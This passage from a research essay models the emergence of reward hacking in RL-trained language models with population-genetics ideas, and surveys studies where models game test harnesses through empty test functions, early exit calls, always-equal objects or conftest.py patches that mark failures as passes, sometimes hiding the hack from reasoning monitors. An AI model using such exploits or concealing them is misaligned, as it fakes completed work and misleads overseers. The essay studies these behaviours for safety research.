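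On hard tasks, GRPO's normalisation also makes the penalty for a failed attempt small. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the advantage of an undetected exploit from the number of rollouts in its group that pass. The same formula gives the penalty for a failed attempt. The values below are for groups of 16 and a pass-or-fail reward.

| Passing rollouts in the group | Advantage of a successful attempt | Advantage of a failed attempt |
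|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 |

On a prompt the model can't solve, a failed exploit attempt therefore loses little or no reward. Such prompts have no valley, and training on them also affects the model's behaviour on other prompts. Suppose the model can't solve half the prompts and solves the other half 40% of the time. The average honest solve rate is 20%, but GRPO begins to favour exploit attempts once q reaches about 14%. The hardest prompts may therefore make a valley easier to cross than its average depth suggests.

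Experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues support the view that groups with few passes are important. They resumed training a Qwen3-4B model on LeetCode from step 80, when 24% of its rollouts were exploits, and penalised some of the exploits that a stricter checker caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, hacking late in training was between 36% and 52%.

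Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied the difficulty of the problems in the same environment. If the model writes a run_tests() function, their harness scores the rollout by that function alone, so a fitness valley is possible. All ten runs ended in hacking when Qwen3-4B initially solved the problems 20% of the time. With easier problems, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six in ten runs ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

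Competition with honest answers is enough to explain the delay. At the growth rate for rare one-step exploits, raising h from 20% to 49% doubles the wait. In the run that Li, Wang and colleagues used, where h was 20%, hacking was already well under way by step 80. A deep valley should have produced a much longer delay. Slow growth is a weaker explanation for the runs that never hacked, because Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw little change. Those models may have lost the exploit altogether, through a valley or through sampling, or honest learning may have raised h too quickly for the exploit to catch up.

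### Steps chosen independently

So far, q has been the probability of step B given step A, so training could improve step B within attempts without affecting anything else. Now let the steps be independent, with p as the overall probability of A and q as the overall probability of B. Both together earn 1, either alone earns 0, and neither earns h. The average reward is

J = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)·h

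Adding step A to a rollout gains 1 if B is present and loses h if it isn't. On average the effect is

q − (1 − q)·h = q·(1 + h) − h

which is positive only if q exceeds h/(1 + h). The same condition applies to B with p in place of q. If both probabilities start below this threshold, both decline, and each decline makes the other step less worthwhile. No rebound follows, even with exact gradients.

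For h = 0.2, the threshold is one in six. With p0 = q0 = 5%, each step's probability falls to about 0.5% by time 1,000, and the frequency of complete exploits falls from 1 in 400 rollouts to about 1 in 40,000. In the earlier model with the same starting values, the frequency at time 1,000 is about 1 in 750 and increasing again.

Frequent recombination creates the same trap in a sexual population. Weissman and colleagues' threshold, d/(s + 2d) for a disadvantage d and an advantage s, becomes h/(1 + h) when d = h and s = 1 − h.

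Researchers who train several agents together call this problem relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by how well it works with what the others usually do, so it abandons an action that earns reward only when everyone takes it. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two agents and three actions, A, B and C. The agents earn 3 if both choose A, but lose 6 if only one does. Weissman and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 6/(3 + 12) = 2/5, which matches the threshold in the example. Agents that start by choosing at random take A only a third of the time, which is below that threshold, so both learn to avoid it.

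The failure occurs with several training methods. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that policy gradients can fail this way in cooperative games with continuous actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) measures the failure in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but only if both players cooperate. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27% of the starting points on a grid. A method that takes the other player's learning into account raised this to 42.6%.

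The trap could arise in reward training when separate agents share a reward and act without seeing each other's choices. One agent might redirect the harness to a new test file while another writes the contents of that file. If the first redirects it to a file of genuine but faulty tests, or the second writes an empty file that the harness never loads, both lose reward and learn to stop. Agents that act in turn and can read what came before are closer to the earlier model, because the second agent can learn what to do when the first has already taken step A.

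A single model writing a single rollout is usually in that position too. When it writes the body of run_tests(), the definition line is already in its context, so training can make an empty body more likely there without making it more likely elsewhere. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) found a comparable difference in a game where eight agents hunt prey and are punished for failed attempts to catch it. Agents trained with three methods that did not represent the value of joint actions stopped trying to catch anything and earned nothing. Agents trained with a method whose central value function took every agent's action into account could learn the task.

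## What replaces mutation, drift and lineages in a trained policy

A population can cross a fitness valley when a lineage of single mutants persists until one member acquires the second mutation. A model in training has no such lineages, because it samples every rollout afresh and the trainer normally discards the rollouts after the update.

### Partial exploits leave no descendants

A rollout with step A has only one chance to also contain step B, when the model writes it, so a batch of M rollouts contains M·p·q complete exploits on average. In a large population with neutral intermediates, the corresponding rate is N·μ0·√(μ1·s). The square root comes from the few lineages that drift to a large size. In training, every partial exploit counts once, so the rate is proportional to q rather than √q. If partial exploits persisted as neutral mutants do, a second step with a probability of 0.01%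 would act like one with a probability of 1%, and the first complete exploit would arrive a hundred times sooner.

The formula for harmful intermediates, μ1·s/d, also contains a plain product. Its factor 1/d is the average weight of a lineage. When d is 1, single mutants have no offspring and the formula reduces to μ1·s. For discovery, every partial exploit is therefore equivalent to a lethal mutation, even one that loses no reward. A loss of reward still matters in a valley, but it acts through the updates, which lower p from one batch to the next.

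Deng and colleagues built the same assumption into their simulator of hacking runs. At each step, the simulator uses a prompt's current probabilities to draw the numbers of correct, hacking and other rollouts. It keeps no record of individual rollouts.

Some trainers reuse rollouts. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) studies GRPO with replay and describes a run whose outputs seemed to lose variety later than usual. Replay lets one rollout influence several updates, but the rollout's text stays the same, so a stored partial exploit can't gain its missing step. A trainer would have to restart generation from the middle of stored rollouts to produce anything like a lineage.

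A policy does keep the probability of step B given step A, even after step A has become rare. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured a similar effect in arithmetic. It split valid solutions at their first arithmetic operator and compared the probabilities the model gave each part after 25 and after 275 training steps. On geometric average, the openings became about 4,900 times less probable, and the remainders only about 21 times. When the prompt supplied one finished calculation, the model after 275 training steps completed the intended kind of solution in 21% of attempts, compared with 1.5% when it was only asked to try again.

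These solutions were legitimate, but a valley exploit has the same structure. Training could make attempts at the exploit very rare while leaving the model nearly as able as before to finish one it starts. A population whose single mutants have died out keeps no comparable ability to complete the crossing.

### How large the random changes are

In the standard Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, each of N offspring has a randomly chosen parent, so the frequency x of a neutral type changes with variance x(1 − x)/N per generation. For a rare type, this is about x/N.

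To find the equivalent for training, suppose that step A has no connection with reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) writes out the softmax update for a single sample: the sampled action's logit rises by the learning rate times (1 − x) times its advantage, and the other logits fall in proportion to their own probabilities. With one logit z for step A against everything else, M rollouts give

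Δz = (η/M) · Σ A_i (a_i − x)

where a_i is 1 if rollout i contains step A and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of a_i is x(1 − x). If the advantages have mean zero and variance σ², then

Var(Δz) ≈ η²·σ²·x(1 − x)/M

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, has the same noise term for a single logit. Converting it into a change in probability multiplies Δz by the softmax slope, x(1 − x), and so multiplies the variance by the square of that slope. For a rare step,

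Var(Δx) ≈ η²·σ²·x³/M

A replicator-type update gives a different answer. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives such an update from the natural policy gradient, which corrects for the softmax slope. The correction divides Δz by x(1 − x), the slope then cancels, and

Var(Δx) ≈ η²·σ²·x/M

This has the Wright–Fisher form, with an effective population size of M/(η²σ²). *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) matches the natural policy gradient term by term to Kimura's equation for selection, mutation and drift. There too, a higher learning rate acts like a smaller population.

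Rad and colleagues also compare the sampling noise from finite groups of rollouts to genetic drift, and their noise term has the replicator form. This seems inconsistent with their growth equation for GRPO, which passes advantages through the softmax slope twice. Sampling noise should also pass through the slope twice, which adds the factor x².

The difference is very large for rare steps. The table gives the typical random change in one generation or update as a percentage of x, for M = 1,024 and η = σ = 1.

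| Frequency x | Population of 1,024, or replicator-type update | Softmax update | Population with the same noise as the softmax update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 0.31% | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.10% | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 310% | 0.03% | 100 billion |

The random changes in z accumulate, and are typically large enough to double or halve x after about 0.48·M/(η²·σ²·x) updates. Setting η = 10 and the honest solve rate to 10%, which gives a reward variance of σ² = 0.09, reproduced the timing of Wu and Tang's runs. With the M = 256 rollouts per update used in those runs, a neutral step at x = 1% would take about 1,400 updates to double or halve by chance, and a step at 10% about 140. Random drift could therefore make a neutral partial exploit more common only if the step is already fairly common, the batches are small and the learning rate is high. Even then, drift is just as likely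 to make the step rarer.

A step with a small real advantage spreads faster by selection than by drift. If rollouts with step A solve 11% of problems and those without it solve 10%, selection raises the share of rollouts containing step A from 1% to 2% in about 500 updates under the same settings. Prompts on which every rollout fails add no drift.

### Extinction and fixation

Drift in a population ends when a type disappears or takes over, but a softmax policy can't lose an action this way, because the action's logit almost stops moving once its probability is tiny. Lattimore's bound implies that a logit starting at zero has at most a 1% chance of falling below about −11.5 within 1,000 units of training time.

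Permanent extinction requires refitting the model to its own output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses simple word-count models that generate a corpus, learn from it and generate the next one. When each corpus fully replaces the last, word frequencies follow exact Wright–Fisher drift, and a word missing from one corpus never returns. A policy update, by contrast, only adjusts existing logits, so the probability of a rare step barely falls when the step is absent from a batch.

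Takeover by a neutral type has a counterpart in policy training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when several actions are equally good and one is bad, policy-gradient training without a KL penalty eventually puts all the policy's probability on a single good action. The same holds for simplified GRPO if the learning rate is small enough. The good actions could be, for example, correct solutions with and without a genuine run_tests(). If the policy settled on the version with tests, every solution would contain step A and only step B would be missing, as in sequential fixation.

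However, the theorem concerns unlimited training, and training pushes harder on a good action the more common it already is, so a rare partial exploit is unlikely to win. Chance matters more between two common actions. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* describes GRPO as neutral between correct solutions, so batch sampling can make their relative shares drift. Lattimore shows that policy gradient can in effect choose at random between two nearly equal actions while it eliminates many poor ones.

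### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but most trainers use AdamW, whose momentum has little effect on drift. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes momentum as spreading each gradient over the current and later updates. The total weight of each gradient stays the same, so over long periods the random changes in z add up as before. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum only smooths them over roughly ten updates.

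AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which could matter more. If a parameter affects only step A, its gradients shrink as the step gets rarer, so the division would make the noise in z independent of x. The variance of Δx would then scale with x², between the softmax and replicator cases. Parameters that affect many behaviours would not show this effect.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, provide some evidence on how much difference AdamW makes. They found that typical gradient sizes varied about 22 times less between parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. The gradients were also smaller overall, so the variation may not have shrunk as much in relative terms as in absolute terms. More directly, they found that plain gradient descent matched or beat AdamW on mathematics and coding tasks. They also found almost no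 correlation (−0.007) between the accumulated momentum and the next gradient, which fits the assumption that noise in successive updates is independent.

### What population size corresponds to

In genetics, N sets the number of chances for a new mutant, the strength of drift and how much room a lineage has to grow. In training, the number of rollouts, M, plays the first role. The equivalent of N for drift is M/(η²·σ²·x²), which changes as the step becomes rarer. Nothing in training corresponds to a lineage's room to grow. More rollouts should therefore produce the first complete exploit after fewer updates, and Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can bring earlier onset.

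The group size G has an effect with no counterpart in biological populations. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses a model that may decline to answer and is penalised for wrong answers. When the probability of answering is far below 1/G, most answers are the only one in their group, and GRPO's normalisation cancels out the size of the penalty. A valley's depth could likewise stop mattering for rare attempts to cross it, provided that all the other rollouts in the group earn the same reward.

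### What plays the part of mutation

A mutation creates a type that was absent before. A softmax policy gives every possible output some probability, so the model can sample the complete exploit from the start. Whatever changes how often the model samples a rare step partly replaces mutation.

The simplest such influence is the sampling temperature T, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. An exploit that depends on one choice with odds of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1 becomes about 4.6 times as frequent at T = 1.2 and about 50 times rarer at T = 0.7. If it needs two choices with odds of 1 in 100 each, the factors are nearly the same, because both odds are raised to the same power before being multiplied.

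Other samplers remove rare tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A mutation is really missing only when one of these rules removes a token it needs. If that token is the one that begins an empty test body, the exploit can't occur, however many rollouts the model produces.

Truncation can also undermine itself if training flattens the policy, because tokens that the sampler never selects could gain probability until some of them pass the cut-off. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves that when the sampler gives more weight to probable tokens than the model does, adding a constant to every advantage changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. A positive constant sharpens the policy and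 a negative one flattens it. Counting over-length answers as failures has the effect of a negative constant, because those answers contain so many tokens. In a 2-billion-parameter model with truncated sampling, this raised entropy, while excluding the long answers from the update lowered it. With exact sampling, the two choices made no noticeable difference.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) and *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) both identify the entropy term with mutation in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. In a population, harmful single mutants persist at a frequency of about μ0/d, the mutation rate divided by the harm, so doubling the harm halves their number. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the odds of making an attempt that loses c in reward, relative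 to not making it, settle at e^(−c/τ). For c = 0.1 and τ = 0.02 this is about 0.7%. Doubling the loss lowers it to 0.0045%, so a bonus that produces enough attempts to cross a shallow valley can produce far too few to cross one twice as deep.

Sampling noise has a weak effect of the same kind. At low probabilities, a random rise in the logit adds slightly more probability than an equal fall removes. Fabbricatore and Palyulin call the resulting term "mutation". With a plain softmax update, it averages only η²·σ²·x²/(2M), which is negligible for rare steps. In simulations of GRPO without clipping, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards raised entropy only when the policy was already strongly skewed. By the same calculation, a policy with two actions gains entropy only if the rarer action has a probability below about 18%.

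Updates on other prompts are probably a larger source of rare steps. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, an additive term makes hacking on one prompt raise the tendency to hack on others, including prompts where no exploit has yet occurred. This resembles migration between patches more than mutation, because the exploit comes from prompts where it is already rewarded.

### When one success is enough

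Once a beneficial mutant is established, chance rarely removes its descendants. By analogy, an exploit is established in training if its first rewarded occurrence leaves a lasting increase in its probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the more probable a correct output is at the start, the more likely it is to gain probability. Whether an exploit becomes established therefore depends on its starting probability, x0, as well as on the reward.

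If the exploit has its own logit, later updates hardly undo the gain. An honest success lowers that logit only in proportion to x, so the loss is tiny when x is 0.01%. Losses are more likely if the exploit shares parameters with other behaviours. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that models regress on prompts they mastered earlier in the same run. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem at a time and found that returning to an earlier problem could suppress abilities gained on others. Ordinary training mixes prompts, which should reduce this interference.

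A simple model shows what such losses imply. Let D be the rise in the exploit's logit since the start of training, and suppose each update erodes it by a fraction f. A KL penalty towards the initial model causes exactly this kind of erosion in the natural-gradient equations of Wang, Shan and colleagues. While the exploit is rare, its frequency is x0·e^D, and the small-group growth law gives

dD/dt = η·√(G − 1)·x0·e^D − f·D

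The two terms can balance only if η·√(G − 1)·x0/f is at most 1/e, because 1/e is the maximum of D·e^(−D). If the quantity is above this limit, the exploit takes over; otherwise the exploit's rate settles slightly above where it started.

With η = 10, G = 16 and f = 1%, the limit is a starting rate of about 1 in 10,000. An exploit that starts at 1 in 100,000 would level off about 4% above its starting rate, and could keep growing only if chance first made it roughly 125 times as common. This barrier doesn't depend on how many steps the exploit has, so even a one-step exploit can fail to establish, and its absence from a long run is not evidence of a valley.

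### Which genetic results carry over

| Result in population genetics | In a trained policy |
|---|---|
| The wait for the first success is exponential | Carries over for as long as x stays constant |
| Frequent recombination traps a population below a threshold frequency | Carries over to steps that the model chooses independently |
| The wait in a valley depends on a product of mutation rates | Altered: discovery depends on p·q with no factor 1/d, and the cost lowers p over time |
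| Drift is weaker in larger populations | Altered: under softmax updates it also weakens as a step gets rarer |
| A new beneficial mutant establishes with probability s | Altered: the outcome depends on x0 and on how quickly other updates erode the gain |
| Mutation keeps harmful types at a frequency of μ0/d | Altered: an entropy bonus keeps them at odds of e^(−c/τ) |
| Neutral lineages reduce the cost of a second mutation to its square root | Fails, because partial exploits leave no descendants |
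| Small populations cross valleys by sequential fixation | Fails for rare steps in runs of ordinary length |
| Rare types die out by chance | Fails, though truncated sampling can exclude a step completely |

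## How prior knowledge and written reasoning join the steps

The chance of a complete exploit is tiny if a model has to find each step separately. But a model that already knows an exploit, or works one out before writing any code, chooses the steps together. Once it has decided to fake the tests, that decision determines both the function name and the empty body. Partial exploits are then rare, so it hardly matters whether they lose reward, and a fitness valley explains little about how the model reaches the complete exploit.

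### One plan, several steps

Suppose an exploit needs four steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The joint probability is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 0.1% of rollouts contain a plan for the exploit, and that the plan makes each step 90% likely. The joint probability becomes

0.001 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁴

or about one rollout in 1,500. With 1,024 rollouts per update, the first complete exploit takes one or two updates to appear instead of about 100,000.

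The k-step formula also describes the planned exploit's growth if the plan is counted as a fifth step. The relative growth rate is s·x·Σ(1 − p_i)², where the sum is initially 0.999² + 4 × 0.1² ≈ 1.04. For a one-step exploit with the same x0, the sum is almost exactly 1, so the planned exploit grows only about 4% faster at first. Under the plain-gradient law, its x reaches one half after about 1,500/s, compared with about 26 million/s for four independent steps.

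The steps still interact as strongly as before, because the rewards for each combination haven't changed, but the interaction has little effect on training. Even under a harness that gives failed attempts no reward, 66% of planned attempts succeed, so from the start they earn more on average than honest attempts, unless the honest solve rate is higher than 66%.

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited as a block, which geneticists call a supergene if it controls several parts of one complex trait. Recombination rarely breaks up such a block, but the population still has to assemble it first. A plan removes that difficulty too. It is more like a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can bring a bacterium several resistance genes at once, in a combination that evolved elsewhere. Likewise, a language model may have read about an exploit that human programmers put together.

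### Exploits that appear without a written plan

The research group EleutherAI measured how much written reasoning raises the exploit rate. Its coding problems have checkers with 26 kinds of flaw, and each problem statement includes a hint sufficient to exploit the flaw. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints during training. It also trained a second copy on exploit solutions without reasoning, then had that copy reason about the problems. It gave the opening words of this reasoning to the first model to continue.

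At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts when it reasoned from scratch. Starting its reasoning with five words of the copy's reasoning raised this rate to 4.1%, and starting with 100 words raised it to 18.6%. Openings about exploiting the checker written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never raised the rate above 0.9%.

EleutherAI then used importance sampling to estimate how often the model would exploit a checker unaided. This method weights each success by the probability that the model would write the opening itself, divided by the probability that the copy would. The model had about a 1 in 7 million chance of writing a typical five-word opening, so most of the weights were tiny.

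| Checkpoint | Exploit rate estimated from planned openings | Exploit rate measured directly | Exploits whose reasoning had no exploit-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 | 3 of 4 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 | 35 of 56 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 | 32 of 192 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were between about 60 and 100,000 times too low. Part of the error is statistical, because each early estimate depended on a handful of successes with very uneven weights. Judging by the word search, another cause is that most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning about the problem. EleutherAI describes them as looking accidental. Exploit-minded reasoning became common only after the exploits themselves did, so a written plan can't have joined the steps in most early exploits.

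The model could still have produced those exploits whole, from knowledge that it didn't write down. The experiment can't distinguish this from assembling them step by step, because every fine-tuning example contained a complete exploit and every prompt contained a hint. At least under supervised training, complicated exploits started later but caught up quickly. Four of the more complicated types had no successes before checkpoint 25, when their rate was 0.1%. By checkpoint 76 it was 33%, close to the average of 35% for all types.

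*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied the number of reasoning steps in an exploit more directly. Its mathematics prompts leaked the correct answer, either openly or as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The more calculation the leak required, the longer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took to learn to exploit it during reinforcement learning. A larger model monitoring the written reasoning detected the exploits that required more calculation but missed direct copying. Longer exploits may therefore depend more on written reasoning. However, the delay doesn't establish that there is a valley, because extra calculation also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, which lowers the exploit's success rate at the start of training.

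### Being able to hack and trying to

An instruction to look for exploits can make a model try them, even though it gives no new information about how to carry them out. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 problems of the same kind. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt included an instruction to look for exploits. In one example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of the rise in that measure came from honest but faulty code that a weak checker had passed.

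EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits found without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were about equally able to exploit the checkers, but Qwen rarely did so unprompted. This comparison comes closer to separating ability from the tendency to try than the importance-sampling study does, and it supports the objection. A single instruction brought out all the steps of an exploit together, which would be surprising if the steps were independent habits.

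But a low tendency to try doesn't always prevent hacking. In *Steering RL Training*, the smaller Qwen3-4B hacked after 80 to 100 training steps with thinking mode off and no instruction to cheat. One likely reason is that the same exploit worked on every problem. With 26 kinds of exploit in equal numbers, each kind works on only one problem in 26. If practice on one kind doesn't help with the others, hacking that would have started at step 90 would start at about step 2,300. EleutherAI also suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry hacking over from one problem to another.

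### Documents that describe complete exploits

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In one version of the experiment, they trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to hack and went on to behave badly in unrelated settings. There were three exploits, with different numbers of parts:

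- The code makes an exit call before any test runs, which is a single step.
- The code defines an object that counts as equal to everything and returns it as the answer.
- The model adds a file called conftest.py, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically, and writes code in it that reports failed tests as passed.

Neither Anthropic's model nor its training environments are public, so other researchers have rebuilt the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this first, for the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Two more versions followed, in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

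| Study | Models | Synthetic documents | Exploits also described in the prompt? | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | about 70,000 | No | Both Olmo models hacked, neither GPT-OSS model did |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | about 56,000 | Yes | Nearly every run hacked after 10 to 15 steps |
| Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder (7B and 14B), Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B | about 49,000 | No | All four models hacked |

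Golechha and colleagues also checked how the documents had changed the models before reinforcement learning began. The models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% without the documents. On coding tasks without hints, they hacked extremely rarely, whereas the original models never did. The documents had raised x0 from undetectable to slightly above zero, and reinforcement learning could then amplify it. Because the documents described complete exploits, the result is no evidence that training can assemble one from its parts.

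Knowledge alone wasn't enough to make GPT-OSS hack. But both GPT-OSS and the Olmo models hacked under most training settings when the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. GPT-OSS 20B had also hacked readily after EleutherAI fine-tuned it on worked examples. For this model, reading about an exploit during training seems to have raised the starting rate of hacking less than practising one or seeing it described in the prompt.

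Two of the studies kept the prompt's descriptions of the exploits fixed and varied only the encouragement. Olmo 7B always learned to hack with Golechha and colleagues' six wordings, soonest when the prompt asked for it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that prohibitions delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Since the information about the exploits didn't change, the most natural explanation is that the wording changed how often the models tried them.

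The larger Qwen model in the same study mostly used conftest.py, even though a single exit call would have been enough. If reinforcement learning had to find the parts of the conftest.py trick one at a time, it should have been much more likely to find the exit call first. The preference for conftest.py is easier to explain if the model had already learned the trick as a unit. But the choice also depends on the model, since Gemma and Llama settled on the exit call. The trained agents' prompt also included part of the trick, the fact that pytest loads extra files before the tests run.

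These models often hacked without writing a plan that a reader would recognise. A judge model compared the reasoning with the code and found that about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks were hidden or disguised, compared with nearly 100% for Llama and Gemma. The number of parts in a hack doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen model, which used the exit call, had almost the same figure as the larger one, which used conftest.py.

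The very early onset of hacking in Jose and Stastny's runs is weaker evidence about valleys. Their documents gave the model knowledge of hacking and also presented it as acceptable, and the prompt contained hints. The tests were also deliberately wrong, so an honest solution's chance of passing, h, was near zero and there was no valley to cross.

### Exploits learned from a few examples

Supervised examples can teach a model an exploit even when most of them are honest. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with the problem and its solution and one with the test. It can edit both, and it earns the reward if the test passes.

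Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) happened to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still cheated in almost no rollouts at the start of reinforcement learning, but their cheating rates later peaked at 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate also stayed near zero.

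Those examples also affected the form of the exploit. The fine-tuned 7B model cheated almost exclusively by replacing the test with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target number to match the result of its own expression and never touched the test file.

The fine-tuned model's training data included complete exploits, so its cheating shows that a learned behaviour was amplified. The 3B model's exploit looks more like the assembly of two steps, because it needs both a changed target and an expression that equals it. But a failed honest attempt already supplies the expression and its value, without any plan to cheat, so only the target has to change. In one transcript, the model tries to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, reaches 175, and then writes 175 as the target.

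### Plans that fail in execution

The objection holds only if a plan succeeds often enough. When failed attempts earn nothing, the plan's success rate must exceed h, so each step of a four-step plan must succeed with probability above h^(1/4). This threshold is 67% when h is 0.2 and 80% when h is 0.4. The table extends the earlier attempt-and-success equations to four steps with separate logits.

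| Probability of each step, given the plan | Share of plans that succeed | What happens to planned attempts when h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | They become more common from the start |
| 60% | 13% | They fall by about a sixth, then recover |
| 40% | 2.6% | They fall to 1.4% of their starting frequency before recovering |

In the last case, a plan that starts in 0.1% of rollouts becomes so rare that, with 1,024 rollouts per update, it would appear only about once every 70 updates. The four steps have become two, attempting the exploit and carrying it out, with a deep valley between them.

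Recorded success rates are often low enough for this to matter. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations. They then gave it simple Python problems and the grading code, including comments that a solution could overwrite the test function. The model tried this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without training on the documents, it tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

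Only one attempt in three worked, despite the comments. Honest solutions to such simple problems probably pass more often than that, so a harness that relied only on the overwritten function would at first make attempts rarer. But with rates this low, the one-in-three figure may be based on only a few successes.

At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, even 100 words of exploit-minded reasoning led to a successful exploit only 18.6% of the time. That figure may understate how often real attempts succeed, because the model could have dropped the plan and tried to solve the problem honestly. The early test rewrites that Wu and Tang recorded are clearer evidence of a gap between planning an exploit and succeeding at it, because those models did attempt the exploit and usually failed.

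Even an unreliable plan can spread if the model uses it selectively. In both transcripts that Khalifa and colleagues print, the model turns to the exploit only after its honest attempts have failed. By then, continuing honestly would almost certainly earn no reward, so the average solve rate no longer measures what the model gives up by trying the exploit. If honest work would succeed in only 1% of such rollouts, a plan that succeeds 2.6% of the time raises the expected reward from the start.

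## What recorded training runs show about the timing of onset

Four sets of training runs record the onset of hacking closely enough to compare with the theory, though none was designed to look for a valley. Two of them, from Deng and colleagues and from *Steering RL Training*, involve overwritten tests. The third, from Beigi and colleagues, involves three ways of cheating a Python test harness. The fourth comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which describes CHERRL, an environment in which a language model grades answers and gives a hidden bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase.

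A late onset in these runs could come from slow growth of a rare behaviour, competition with honest reward, slow spread between prompts, the need to learn some capability first, or a fitness valley that training has to cross.

### Four definitions of onset

| Study | Model | Onset is the training step at which | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B and 4B | half of all rollouts are hacks | varies with the training recipe |
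| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | exploits outnumber correct solutions | about 80–100 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | a quarter of rollouts are hacks, at two evaluations in a row | about 164 |
| CHERRL | Qwen3-4B | the bonus inflates the average reward and the feature is common among top-scoring answers | 68–478, or never |

These differences in threshold hardly matter when hacking rises fast. Under the plain-gradient law, if an exploit starts at a rate of 0.1%, the rise from 25% to 50% takes about half a percent of the total time to reach 50%. The threshold matters more when hacking levels off early. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate ended near 65% in the 14B model but at 48% in a 7B model, so a 50% threshold would count the smaller model as never having hacked.

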